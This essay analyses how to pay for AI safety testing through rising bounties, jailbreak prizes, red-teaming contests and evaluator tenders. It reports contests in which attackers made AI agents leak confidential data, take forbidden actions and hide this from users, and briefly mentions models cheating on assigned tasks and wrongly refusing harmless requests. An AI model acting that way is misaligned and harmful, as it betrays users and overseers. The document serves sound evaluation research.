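The formula also leaves out reports of other flaws, which reset the reward but leave her flaw unreported. Suppose the chance of such a report is 2% a day, or one every 50 days on average. With the same starting reward, growth and 1% rediscovery rate as before, she should now report at about $7,000, after 20 days instead of 50. At that point, waiting another day would add $100 to the reward, which about equals her average loss from the two risks. She has a 1% chance of losing the whole $7,000 to rediscovery, an average loss of $70. She also has a 2% chance of a reset, which would leave her finding worth about $5,500 to her, an average loss of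 another $30.

Finders wait much less when reports are frequent, but the reward then seldom grows much, and the developer could get a similar result by posting a fixed bounty near the starting reward. The reward has time to grow if reports are rare, which gives finders more reason to wait.

### Using a rising reward for AI systems

AI developers update their models and safeguards often, and an update can remove a flaw before its finder has reported it. If updates remove the flaw at a constant rate *u*, she should report it when the reward reaches *r*/(*h* + *u*). If the reward grows by $100 a day, the rediscovery rate is 1% and the daily chance that an update removes the flaw is 2%, that level is about $3,333. The reward starts at $5,000, so she should report the flaw as soon as she finds it.

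A rising reward works only if updates come as a surprise. If the developer announces that it will replace a filter in 30 days, a researcher can wait until day 29 to report a flaw. The developer also has to stop paying for flaws that no longer work, which will annoy researchers who were still writing their reports when the update arrived.

Updates also make the cost to break harder to measure. If a reward goes unclaimed for 60 days while the developer releases three versions of its filter, the developer still doesn't know whether any one version would withstand 60 days of searching. It could start a new auction for each version, but researchers would have less time to recover the cost of learning how each one works.

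The most serious problem is the harm that can occur while a finder waits. In the example with a 50-day wait, the flaw stays unreported for an average of 39 days, allowing for the chance that someone else reports it earlier. Suppose an attacker has a 0.2% chance of finding it each day, and an attack would cost the developer $250,000. The chance of an attack before anyone reports the flaw is then about 7.5%, so the delay costs the developer about $18,800 on average, which is more than the $10,000 reward. If the flaw could help someone make a biological weapon, the harm could be far larger, and the public would bear most of it.

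Ozment thought the case for his auction was clearest before release, when a delay can't harm customers. That should also be true of AI systems, but a testing deadline can lead researchers to report flaws too late. If testing lasts 30 days and the reward grows by $100 a day from $5,000, a researcher who finds a flaw on the first day has reason to wait until the last, when she can get $8,000. By then the developer has no time left to repair it. The developer can limit this delay by letting the reward grow for only the first ten days, after which waiting earns nothing more.

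None of the AI bounties named so far uses a reward that grows each day and then resets, although a smaller or private programme may have tried one. The closest examples are fixed bounties that developers have raised in steps. Anthropic raised its maximum reward for a universal jailbreak from $15,000 to $25,000 in May 2025. A researcher who had a jailbreak and knew about the increase a month beforehand would have gained on average by waiting to report it, unless the chance of someone else reporting it first was above about 1.7% a day.

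A developer can raise a fixed bounty this way without encouraging people to wait, as long as it promises in advance to pay the difference to anyone who reported recently. OpenAI decided to top up awards from the previous 30 days. A longer period would cost more, but it would make sense for jailbreaks that few people can find, since their finders have the least reason to hurry.

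## Using prizes and tenders to buy evaluations

Rising rewards and fixed bounties both pay for flaws, but a developer buying an evaluation may gain little from a tenth working jailbreak. The developer may instead want the most skilled attack available, a search that covers every kind of forbidden request, or credible evidence that capable people tried to break the filter and failed.

The case for a posted price applies when a developer wants every vulnerability report on offer. A developer usually needs only one good evaluation, so potential evaluators have to compete. They can do this in a contest, where each entrant does the evaluation before the developer awards a prize, or in a tender, where they bid for the contract and only the winner does the work.

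### What entrants spend

Economists model a prize contest as an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays her bid and the highest bidder wins the prize. In most AI contests the bids are hours of work, but in one run by Stormrae (2026), a company that runs AI-testing games, people also paid cash. They bought credits to send messages to an AI agent that controlled a pot of cryptocurrency, and 70% of the credit money went into the pot. By the company's own count, 14,959 people sent 64,526 messages, and five of them won a total of just over $28,000. If the whole pot came from credits, entrants spent about $40,000. They averaged only about four messages each, so the contest was a weak test of what a determined attacker could do.

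Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The All-Pay Auction with Complete Information*, work out how much entrants spend when they all value the prize equally. Suppose a developer offers $50,000 to whichever of several equally skilled teams does the most testing. On average, the teams together do $50,000 worth of work. If they all follow the same strategy, the winning team does an average of about $33,300 of that work when there are two teams, but only about $26,300 when there are ten.

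A developer that will use only the best entry should therefore invite a few strong teams. One that wants broad coverage can also use the losing entries, as long as the teams didn't all try the same things. The model leaves out differences in talent, which favour a larger contest because an open call may attract someone very good the developer wouldn't have thought to invite.

Judging the entries also costs money. In 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, described a contest in which OpenAI asked the public for examples of problematic ChatGPT answers. OpenAI received 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 each in credits for its models. If each entry took a $100-an-hour employee 15 minutes to judge, the judging cost $37,500, nearly four times the value of the prizes. One researcher thought that none of the entries had taught OpenAI's staff anything valuable, and mainly blamed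 the contest's design. The researcher would instead ask each entrant for a set of examples of the same problem.

### Dividing the prize money

A first-to-succeed prize rewards speed. It suits a developer that needs only one working jailbreak to decide against a release, because the search can end once somebody succeeds. But entrants have little reason to be thorough, and they will probably all start with the same obvious ideas. The developer pays only once for this duplicated work, but it may learn little from it. Someone who finds a different jailbreak after the prize is won has no financial reason to write it up, and someone who made partial progress may never mention it.

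With ranked prizes, entrants keep working until the deadline and hand in what they have, because a partial result may still win something, so the buyer sees much more of the losers' work. But entrants will concentrate on whatever the scoring rewards. Twitter's 2021 contest for finding bias in its image-cropping tool gave more points for harms that affected more people. As Kucenko and colleagues recount, the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, objected that this discouraged people from looking for bias against small groups. Twitter did set aside $2,000 of the $7,000 in prizes for the most innovative and the most generalisable entries, $1,000 each, which gave entrants some reason to try unusual ideas.

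In a shared pool, every success earns an equal share of a fixed sum. If ten equally skilled people share $15,000 in proportion to their successes, each keeps working until another dollar's worth of effort brings in only a dollar. Together they do $13,500 worth of work, compared with $7,500 if only two people share the pool. Most people who find something get paid, so they have a reason to reveal it. But an easy success earns as much as a hard one, and if two people find the same flaw, both usually get paid.

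In *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (2001), Moldovanu and Sela find that a single prize in a ranked contest produces the most total effort if each extra hour of work is no harder on an entrant than the hour before. If each extra hour is harder, several prizes can work better. This seems to be the case for people who test AI systems in the evenings after another job. A second or third prize also helps those who can't risk a month's work on coming first.

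### OpenAI's prize for a universal jailbreak

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) was a first-to-succeed contest, despite its name. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI invited people with experience in AI testing, security, or chemical and biological risk to attack the model's safeguards. It approached a vetted list of trusted testers and took applications, which asked for an affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. Applications closed on 15 September 2025 and testing began the next day, under a non-disclosure agreement.

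OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first entrant to find a single prompt that would make GPT-5 answer ten chemical and biological safety questions, each from a fresh chat, without triggering moderation. It offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers using several prompts, and could make smaller awards for partial success.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 prize but cut the questions to five and limited testing to the model in Codex Desktop, a coding application. It also dropped the separate prize for using several prompts. In July 2026 OpenAI turned the contest into an ongoing private programme with rolling applications, starting with GPT-5.6, and raised the reward to $50,000.

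The July announcement offers $50,000 for "a universal jailbreak" and no longer limits the reward to the first. If OpenAI now pays for each new one, the programme has become a fixed bounty. Suppose ten testers each have an independent 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%, so under the old rules each tester could expect about $1,000 from the $25,000 prize. Under the new rules, each can expect $2,500 if OpenAI pays for every success, but only about $2,000 if it still pays just the first.

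None of these amounts would cover a long search. At $100 an hour, a tester who expected to need 100 hours would have to be at least 40% sure of winning the $25,000 prize to break even, or 20% sure of winning $50,000.

### What an unclaimed prize shows

The July announcement doesn't mention a winner of either earlier prize. If nobody won them, OpenAI could conclude only that the people it admitted had not found a single prompt that met its conditions in the time they spent. Such a prompt might still exist, and an attacker might succeed if he used several prompts or needed answers to only two of the questions.

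If nobody wins, the result is easier to interpret in an invited contest than in a public bounty, because the organiser knows who took part and can ask how long they worked. Suppose 20 equally capable teams all make a serious attempt and fail. The developer can then be 95% confident that each team's chance of success was below about 14%, because at 14% there would be only about a 5% chance of all 20 failing. If only ten of the teams really tried, the limit rises to about 26%. Bringing it below 5% would take about 60 serious attempts.

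Changes in the rules also make it hard to compare one contest with the next. A prompt with an independent 70% chance of working on each question would pass a ten-question test about 3% of the time and a five-question test about 17% of the time. The five questions may have been harder, but outsiders can't check this because OpenAI hasn't published them.

A developer that wants to use an unclaimed prize as evidence should at least publish how many people tested, how many hours they spent, and how far the best attempt got. It could also pay testers for some of their hours, as Anthropic did with its $50 payments. People who thought they were unlikely to win would then have another reason to take part, and the developer would have a better record of the failed attempts.

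### A contest with 1.8 million attacks

Much larger contests have tested AI agents. The security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran one from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Participants tried to make anonymised agents violate their rules, for example by revealing confidential data or taking forbidden actions. Each successful attack was called a "break". The institute was the main sponsor, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers added to the prize money. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* set out how the organisers would divide the $171,800 in prize money.

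| Prize | Total | What earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboards | $86,000 | Breaking the most combinations of model and forbidden behaviour |
| Shared pools | $45,000 | An equal share for each break |
| First-break bonuses | $25,800 | Being the first to break a model on every behaviour released in that round |
| Over-refusals | $10,000 | Harmless requests that a model wrongly refused |
| Newcomers | $5,000 | $100 each for the first 50 new users to succeed |

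The contest therefore combined all three ways of paying. It also paid for evidence about over-refusals, which a bounty for jailbreaks would not cover. That evidence matters because a developer can make almost any filter hard to break by having it refuse too much.

Nearly 2,000 people took part in Gray Swan's competition, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 breaks across 22 models and 44 behaviours. It paid 161 people, so about 92% of participants won nothing. The top ten people on the leaderboard together won about $53,700, or 31% of the money. The largest total among them was $9,262, which would pay for about 93 hours at $100 an hour.

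Five people tied for first place with 924 breaks each, and the organisers ranked them by speed. The five had probably run out of things to break, although Gray Swan didn't publish the maximum. Once several people reach the maximum, a leaderboard can't measure differences in skill between them, and the last part of the prize money rewards only speed.

There were 968 possible combinations of model and behaviour, so participants broke each one about 64 times on average. Under a bounty, most of these would count as duplicates, though some participants no doubt used different methods. In an evaluation, the repetition is useful because it shows how often attacks succeed. Attacks succeeded once in every 68 attempts against the most resistant model, a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and once in every 15 against the least resistant, Meta's Llama 3.3. A pass-or-fail test would have ranked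 all the models equally, because each failed many times on every behaviour.

Those rates apply to the people who took part and the rules they followed. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the participants as expert testers, but the organisers also paid newcomers. The rules banned automated attacks, which a real attacker could use. Participants earned nothing extra for breaking the same behaviour twice on the same model, so they had a reason to move on after one success, which tends to lower the measured rate for models that are easy to break.

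### The 2026 results

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later three-week competition to hijack AI agents, with a $40,000 prize pool. To win, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and usually also hide this from the user. After removing duplicate attacks, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes by 464 people. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

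The prize money was about $86 per participant in both contests, less than one hour's pay for the researcher in the earlier examples. This isn't unusual, since Rethink Priorities estimates that traditional bug bounties attract about one participant per $50 of prize money. Many people clearly take part for fun, for practice or to be noticed. The top ten in the 2025 contest also got fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK institute. One regular entrant, a security engineer at a games company, started because he found it funny to watch the models fail. He earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges over almost a year, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*.

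A drawback of cheap labour for an evaluator is that a few people do most of the useful work. Dziemian and colleagues warn that a small number of skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. If two of them had not taken part, some models might have looked safer. The organisers spread the work across the models by hiding their names and shuffling their order for each participant, and most of the 13 models had between 130 and 160 attackers.

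Successes also rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest. If participants had been running out of attacks, later attempts should have succeeded less often. The end of the contest therefore gives no indication of how many attacks remain, and a sponsor that wanted a complete list would have had to keep paying.

The organisers gave attackers more information than they would normally have, including the conversation so far and the exact action to aim for, but only one turn to succeed. Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit for such attacks. A developer can't use them to estimate how often its customers will suffer an attack.

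The sponsors received much more than the winning entries. Each developer got the attacks on its own models, and the UK institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, got the full set. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks which beat the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones too, but not the other way round. An organiser with a small budget could therefore offer more for breaking the most resistant model, then try the successful attacks on the others itself.

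Gray Swan has since repeated the contest several times, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection. Reflection, an AI developer, is co-sponsoring a further three-week round against agents in commercial use. The prize money has also grown, and Gray Swan offered $300,000 when it relaunched its contest platform in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

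### Prizes for building a test

A buyer can also offer a prize for the test itself. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, did this with SafeBench, a competition for new benchmarks of AI risk. The blogger pratikdhanave (2025) reported in *AgentDojo wins the Center for AI Safety SafeBench competition* that the $50,000 first prize went to AgentDojo, which measures whether an agent can resist hijacking and still do its job.

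A prize suits benchmark development because one group's use of a benchmark doesn't limit another's, and the judges can try it before they pay. However, AgentDojo had already appeared at a leading AI conference in 2024, so it might have been built without the prize. Researchers often have academic reasons to publish benchmarks, so a sponsor that wants more of them should look for tests that are useful but hard to publish.

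Benchmarks also go out of date, which is why Dziemian and colleagues plan to keep running new competitions. A sponsor could hold back part of the prize and pay it a year later if the creators have kept their benchmark current.

Judging is easier when the organiser can score entries automatically. In Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which ran from September to November 2026, entrants wrote code to predict whether an AI system had answered a benchmark question correctly. The organisers scored the code on answers they had never released, so entrants couldn't memorise them. They promised co-authorship of the final paper to every team that submitted an entry. The ten best teams had to publish their code to appear in the ranking, which makes the runners-up's work public as well as the winner's.

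### Choosing a firm by price and quality

A tender wastes less work than a contest, which matters when the work is expensive. Ten teams may do the full evaluation in a contest so that the buyer can use one result, whereas firms that lose a tender have spent time only on their proposals. Bidding can also save the buyer money. An evaluator can't spend the same time on two jobs, so a firm with a free month has good reason to cut its price to fill it.

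But the lowest bidder may run the worst test. *Design Competition Through Multidimensional Auctions* (Che, 1993) studies tenders in which firms offer both a price and a level of quality. The buyer announces a formula that turns each offer into a score, and the highest score wins. The simplest formula is the value of the work to the buyer minus the price.

Before choosing among the three firms that quoted $42,000, $48,000 and $60,000 to test the biological-weapons filter, the developer gives each a practice copy with 25 planted flaws and counts how many it finds. The developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the real filter has a serious flaw, and that catching it before release would save $250,000. A test by a firm that finds 40% of flaws is then worth 0.4 × 0.5 × $250,000, or $50,000.

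| Firm | Price | Planted flaws found | Value of the test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $42,000 | 10 of 25 | $50,000 | $8,000 |
| B | $48,000 | 14 of 25 | $70,000 | $22,000 |
| C | $60,000 | 16 of 25 | $80,000 | $20,000 |

Firm B wins. If the developer had simply taken the lowest price, it would have hired firm A and been $14,000 worse off.

The developer can pay firm B the $48,000 it bid. It can also use a second-score rule, which pays the winner the highest price that would have matched the runner-up's score. The runner-up, firm C, scored $20,000, so firm B would receive $50,000, the developer's full budget. Che shows that the two rules leave the buyer equally well off on average, under conditions like those of the revenue equivalence theorem.

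He also finds that the buyer should give quality slightly less weight than it deserves. In his model, the firm that can produce quality most cheaply also offers the most of it, so a lower weight reduces its lead over its rivals and therefore its profit. When the model doesn't fit, a lower weight can raise the price instead. Here the runner-up offers the highest quality, and if the developer counted each dollar of quality as 80 cents, it would have to pay firm B $52,000 under the second-score rule. The buyer also has to stick to the announced formula after seeing the bids, even if another firm now looks better.

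The larger problem is measuring how good the firms are. With only 25 planted flaws, firm B's result of 56% has a standard error of about ten percentage points, equivalent to about $12,400 in the score. Firms B and C are only $2,000 apart, so the developer can't reliably choose between them based on the trial. The trial does give some reason to doubt firm A. The developer could plant more flaws, but each firm would want payment for a longer trial, and planted flaws may not resemble the ones that matter.

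### When the buyer can't judge quality

If the developer can't measure quality at all, bidding can do harm. Suppose half of testing firms are careful and half are careless, but their reports look the same. A careful test costs the firm $40,000 and is worth $80,000 to the developer. A careless one costs $20,000 and is worth $10,000.

The developer asks three firms to bid and pays the winner the second-lowest bid. The chance that at least one firm is careless is seven in eight, and a careless firm then always wins because it can bid less. The developer loses $11,250 on average. More bidders would only make a careless winner more likely.

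Now suppose the developer picks one firm at random and offers $40,000. Either kind of firm accepts, so the developer gets a test worth $45,000 on average, for an average gain of $5,000. It pays careless firms far too much, but at least it hires a careful one half the time.

Manelli and Vincent (1995), in *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms*, prove a general version of this. An auction can be the wrong method when sellers know their own quality, better quality costs more to supply, and the buyer values the improvement by more than it costs. Under some conditions, the buyer does best by making take-it-or-leave-it offers to the sellers one at a time. An auction works well when differences in quality matter less to the buyer than differences in cost.

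AI testing is probably closer to the first case. A careless firm would report finding nothing, as would a careful firm that tested a strong filter. A buyer that can't run a trial or check a firm's past work would therefore do better to negotiate with a firm it trusts than to invite low bids. Bidding makes more sense for routine work, such as running an existing benchmark, because the buyer can repeat a sample of the tests to check the firm's work.

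### Paying for the work and not for the answer

The developer can give the firm a reason to work hard without paying more for one verdict than another. Paying for each flaw encourages the firm to exaggerate minor ones, and a bonus for a clean report would be worse. A flat fee avoids both problems but pays the firm the same amount even if it hardly tries.

Planted flaws can help here too. In the copy that the firm tests, the developer could switch the filter off for ten narrow topics without telling the firm which ones, and offer it $30,000 plus $2,000 for each one it finds. If a careful search finds six and a careless one finds one, being careful earns the firm an extra $10,000, which covers the additional work if that costs $8,000. The firm's pay doesn't depend on whether it finds any real flaws, so it has no financial reason to hide them or make them up.

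The hope of being rehired can undermine any of these contracts, even if the developer never asks for a favourable result. Suppose a firm makes $10,000 profit on each evaluation, and the developer rehires it 90% of the time after a clean report but only 50% of the time after an unfavourable one. A firm that always writes clean reports can expect a total profit of $100,000. Writing one unfavourable report lowers that to $60,000, so a firm that honestly reports a problem loses four times what it makes on the job.

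The simplest remedy is for someone other than the developer to choose the firm. Developers could pay into a common fund and let a public institute hire the evaluators. The 2025 agent challenge used a partial version of this arrangement. Developers contributed to the prizes, but experts from the British and American institutes calibrated the automatic judging, and the British institute decided appeals.

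An evaluator can also pay for its own work. Gray Swan funds its public safety benchmarks itself, keeps editorial control and has published a conflict-of-interest policy, while still doing private evaluations for AI developers (Gray Swan, 2026). This is better than letting a developer pay for its own public score, but Gray Swan still wants those developers as customers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to Forbes. There is no evidence that either fact has affected a result, but when Gray Swan announced that OpenAI and Anthropic models were the least likely to cheat on their assigned tasks, readers had good reason to check the underlying data, which the company has made available.

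Testers may also wonder who benefits from their work. Gray Swan told entrants in the 2025 challenge that it didn't train its defences on their attacks. Forbes later reported that the company uses data from its contest platform to train both an automated attacker and a commercial filter. The statement may have covered only that challenge, or the policy may have changed. An organiser that plans to sell products based on the entries should say so in the rules, because some people who would accept $86 to help make AI safer would want more to help build a commercial product.

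Independent evaluators can end up with less access to the model. In Rethink Priorities' preferred scheme, an outside body sets the standard and pays anyone who shows that a model fails it, but the testers would use only the versions available to the public. Its proposal to give trusted testers deeper access relies on the developer to run the programme. A developer that wants both independence and deeper access could let a public institute choose the evaluation firm, give that firm the unreleased model, pay the full fee in advance, and agree beforehand that the institute will publish the verdict, whatever it is.

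## Handling duplicate findings and competing buyers

Duplicate findings are useful in an evaluation, but a developer running a bounty normally pays only the first team to report a flaw. Researchers therefore compete for a reward that only one team can have, even though anyone could still copy the report freely. Buyers also compete if one of them will pay to keep a flaw from everyone else.

### Paying one finder or several

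Suppose three teams will find the same jailbreak this month, each equally likely to be first, and the developer has set aside $30,000. If the developer pays only the first team to report, each team has a one-in-three chance of $30,000, an average of $10,000. If it waits until the end of the month and splits the reward equally, each team gets $10,000. It could also pay each later team less, for example $18,000, $9,000 and $3,000, which again averages $10,000 per team.

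| Rule | Average per team | Standard deviation | Gain from coming first, not second | Reward if only one team finds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reporter only | $10,000 | $14,142 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Equal split | $10,000 | $0 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Declining payments | $10,000 | $6,164 | $9,000 | $18,000 |

Teams that dislike risk will strongly prefer the equal split. If a team's utility is the square root of the money it receives, it values a one-in-three chance of $30,000 the same as a certain $3,333. The developer could therefore attract three such teams as well by splitting $10,000 equally among them as by offering a single $30,000 prize.

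If the developer pays only the first team to report, a team that spends two more days testing its jailbreak and writing clear instructions may lose the whole $30,000. If the developer splits the reward equally, no team gains by hurrying, and all three may report on the last day, leaving the filter unrepaired for weeks. The developer can give teams some reason to hurry by splitting the reward only among those that report within a week of the first report, without announcing when that week begins.

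The rules also affect whether teams share their methods. While everyone is still searching, a team with a useful tool will hide it if only the first finder gets paid. If all three teams are certain to succeed and will split the reward, a team loses nothing by lending its tool. But suppose one team has found the jailbreak and the other two each have a 50% chance of finding it in time. Under an equal split, the successful team can expect $17,500 if it keeps quiet and $10,000 if it helps the others. Under the first-only rule, it would already have collected its $30,000 and could explain its method without losing any of it.

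Splitting rewards also encourages fraud. A team that files the same jailbreak under two names gets two of the four shares, or $15,000. With declining payments, a sole finder could raise her total from $18,000 to $30,000 by having two friends submit her finding too. I would therefore split rewards only in an invitation-only programme, where the developer knows who is taking part.

### How often people find the same flaw

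In Ozment's study of Microsoft's bulletins, 7.7% of credited flaws had at least two independent finders. A developer can't compare that figure directly with its own duplicate rate, which is a share of reports rather than flaws. If it receives 100 valid reports covering 80 flaws, with three reports for each of ten flaws and one for each of the other 70, then 20% of the reports are duplicates but only 12.5% of the flaws had more than one finder.

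Duplicate labels in a company's records can also be misleading. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the Chromium and Firefox browsers, counts only the earliest report when the same source reported a flaw more than once. It also excludes cases in which Mozilla, Firefox's developer, opened a more complete report of a flaw and marked the original as a duplicate. Counting these repeat reports as rediscoveries would make flaws look easier to find than they are.

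Developers would most like to know how often attackers find the flaws that researchers report, but this is harder to measure because few attacks leave a public record. The browser study identified only 18 exploited flaws in Firefox and 37 in Chromium.

Genuine duplicates help a developer estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose one team finds ten flaws and another, working separately, finds eight, four of which are the same. The second team found 40% of the first team's flaws. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, there are about 20 in total, and about six are still undiscovered. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. But a developer that refuses to read further reports of a known flaw can't make even this estimate.

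### Whether to penalise duplicates

Some bounty platforms lower a researcher's reputation score when she submits a duplicate. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a paper in *Management Science*, uses a model to examine when this helps the company that pays the bounty. In the model, the company's own staff search for a single flaw, and the company offers a reward to the first outsider to report it. Outsiders also submit worthless reports, and checking them leaves the staff less time to search.

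A penalty for worthless reports makes outsiders check their findings more carefully. The company gets fewer such reports, but outsiders spend less time searching. The company ends up worse off if its own staff are poor at finding flaws and worthless reports are rare or easy to handle. Technology that makes these reports easier to handle doesn't slow outsiders down, so it helps whenever it costs little enough. The paper cites research in which neural networks recognised duplicate software bug reports with up to 98% accuracy, but two differently worded jailbreaks may be much harder to match.

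The model treats duplicate and invalid reports alike, which limits its usefulness to a developer dealing with jailbreaks. Its example of a worthless report is a leaked password that the company has already changed, which the researcher could have discovered by trying the password. But she cannot check whether somebody else has already reported her jailbreak privately. Penalizing her for that duplicate would punish bad luck, and she could avoid the penalty only by sending fewer reports.

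Another assumption in the model is that the company repairs the flaw at once, so a second finder has nothing left to sell. An AI developer may need a month to repair a jailbreak, and until then the second finder has a working jailbreak and no reward for reporting it. If another buyer would give her $2,000, the developer could reasonably pay her $2,500 to keep it secret until the repair is ready. To avoid paying friends whom the first finder told about the jailbreak, the developer can check its usage logs for evidence that the second finder developed it herself.

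Encouraging researchers to share methods also carries a risk. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* points out that shared tools can help attackers as well as researchers, and suggests limiting access to people the programme has verified. For jailbreaks of a biological-weapons filter, I would go further and let participants share only what the developer has approved.

### When two jailbreaks are the same flaw

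A rule against paying for duplicates needs a definition of a duplicate. If each combination of model and forbidden behaviour counts as one flaw, at least 98% of the successful attacks in the 2025 agent contest were duplicates. If every new wording counts as a separate flaw, the contest may have found tens of thousands. Neither definition is much use to a developer that wants to know how many repairs to make.

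A better test is whether the repair for one jailbreak also stops the other. The developer can keep a copy of the filter as it was when the reports arrived, then run the later jailbreak against it 20 times before and 20 times after applying a repair based on the earlier report. If the jailbreak worked 16 times before the repair and once afterwards, it is probably a duplicate. If it still works 15 times, the developer should pay for it as a new flaw. If it works eight times, the developer might pay a partial reward.

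Whether a report counts as a duplicate can depend on which one arrives first. Suppose repairing jailbreak A also stops jailbreak B, but repairing B leaves A working. If A is reported first, B is a duplicate, but if B is reported first, both deserve payment because A exposes a wider weakness.

The developer can exploit this test by retraining its filter on, say, five reports at once. If all five jailbreaks stop working, it can claim that four were duplicates. To prevent this, it should test a repair based on the earlier report alone, or let an outsider group the reports by method before any repairs begin. The outsider's judgement would be less exact than the test, but the developer couldn't save money by making a broader repair.

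### An Excel flaw on eBay

Sellers have twice tried to auction a software flaw publicly. In December 2005, somebody using the name "fearwall" offered a flaw in Microsoft Excel on eBay, with a starting price of one cent. The winner would receive an ordinary spreadsheet and an altered copy that made Excel crash, but no working attack. According to eWeek, the seller said he had already told Microsoft about the flaw, and offered its representatives a 10% discount.

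Bidding had reached $53 after 19 offers when eBay removed the listing, following discussions with Microsoft. eBay said it did so because the listing encouraged illegal activity, according to The Register's *Researchers* (2005). The seller said he had wanted to estimate what a major flaw was worth, but $53 is a poor estimate because eBay stopped the auction early.

The following week he offered a highlighter pen and a poster about information security, and bidding reached $1,200 before eBay removed that listing too. Some researchers thought the listing was a disguised sale of the flaw, which he denied, and The Register later issued a correction. One bidder, Dave Aitel of the security firm Immunity, said he only wanted a souvenir. So the $1,200 isn't a market price for an Excel flaw either.

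Microsoft objected to the idea, arguing that researchers protect customers best by reporting flaws directly to the software's maker. Greg Hoglund, who ran the security firm HB Gary, thought public auctions would frighten companies into spending more on security. He had planned an auction site two years earlier but dropped it because he feared liability. David Endler of TippingPoint, a company that bought flaws to protect its own customers, told The Register that a trusted auction house might work if it verified the flaws, restricted what buyers did with them and gave the software's maker the right of first refusal.

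That last condition would protect users but discourage other bidders. A rival would have to spend time valuing the flaw and win only when the maker, who knows the product best, thought the price too high.

The Excel flaw never sold on eBay. *The Excel Pebble* (2006), a post by the public vulnerability database OSVDB, notes that it may have been sold elsewhere. In March 2006 Microsoft published an advisory covering several Excel flaws. The post suggests that the auction had drawn other researchers' attention to Excel.

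### WabiSabiLabi

WabiSabiLabi, a Swiss company, opened an auction site for security flaws in July 2007. It tested each flaw in its own laboratory and offered three kinds of sale: an auction, a fixed-price sale to any number of buyers, or an exclusive sale to one buyer. It admitted only buyers it had vetted and later took 10% of each sale.

The auction site's first four listings included a flaw in an add-on for the email program Squirrelmail, with bidding at €600. *Bug Brokers* (Vaas, 2007) reports that researchers believed they had found the same flaw after about ten minutes with the code and the site's description. Other critics objected that the company was secretive about who ran it, and that users would be safer if researchers reported flaws to the software's makers.

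*Security vuln auction site pulls in research* (Leyden, 2007) reported that the auction site had received more than 150 submissions in two months and had 1,000 registered sellers. About two-thirds of the submissions passed the company's checks. A year later the company still gave its total as more than 150, so either submissions had nearly stopped or it was repeating an old figure. Its strategy director, Roberto Preatoni, said in Dark Reading's *Online Auction for Vulnerabilities Mulls Shutdown* (2008) that the site had "a lot of researchers submitting, but very little buyers".

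By then WabiSabiLabi was considering closing the auction and selling security appliances, and sharing the revenue with researchers who supplied flaws. It had not made a final decision, but Preatoni said the marketplace had been too far ahead of its time (Lemon, 2008, *WabiSabiLabi could abandon vulnerability auction site*).

HD Moore, who created the hacking toolkit Metasploit, gave two more specific explanations. Advertising an unknown flaw makes other researchers look for it, and it loses its value if they find it. He also said most customers wanted a reliable working attack, which they couldn't write themselves. Aitel, whose company should have been an ideal customer, never bought anything and blamed the kind of flaws on offer.

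Sellers may have taken their best flaws elsewhere. Moore said a private buyer had offered him between $60,000 and $120,000 for each flaw of a certain type in Microsoft's browser. Dark Reading put WabiSabiLabi's sales at no more than €5,000, though Leyden had given a top price of €15,000. Preatoni's arrest in November 2007 probably hurt the company too, although the charges apparently concerned work he did before it existed. WabiSabiLabi shows that attracting sellers isn't enough, but one site with so many problems can't show that public auctions always fail.

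### Why attackers pay for exclusivity

Once a developer has repaired a flaw, it doesn't matter who else has a copy of the report, so the developer has little reason to pay to be the only buyer.

An attacker can use a flaw only until somebody exposes it. Suppose it earns him $500 a day, and each day there is a 1% chance that his use of it alerts the developer. The flaw then lasts 100 days on average, so it is worth $50,000 to him. If four others buy it and each creates the same risk, it lasts about 20 days and is worth $10,000 to each buyer. The seller gains nothing by selling to five buyers instead of one, so she may as well sell to one and promise not to tell the developer.

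If a developer and a criminal bid for the same flaw, the auction determines whether it is repaired or exploited. Suppose the developer would lose $60,000 from an attack, the criminal would make $80,000, and 10,000 customers would lose $100 each. The criminal wins the auction for slightly more than $60,000, although the attack does more than $1 million of damage. If each customer added just over $2 to the developer's bid, the developer could outbid the criminal. But few customers will contribute, because a repair also protects those who don't.

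*Revenue Maximizing Markets for Zero-Day Exploits* (2020) designs a market for both offenders, who want to keep a flaw usable, and defenders, who want protection from it. Both groups' bids determine how long the flaw stays usable. The market is designed to maximize the seller's revenue, and harm to people who don't bid has no effect on the outcome.

Vetting buyers can keep out ordinary criminals but may not keep out other buyers who plan to use the flaws in attacks. In HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, Katie Moussouris, who then worked there, notes that governments pay high prices for flaws they intend to use, and argues that defenders can't simply match those prices. If open bounties for single flaws reached six figures, engineers might leave their jobs to hunt for flaws, leaving too few people to fix them. HackerOne sells bounty services and Facebook funded the research behind the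 article, so neither was neutral, but her concern applies to AI developers too.

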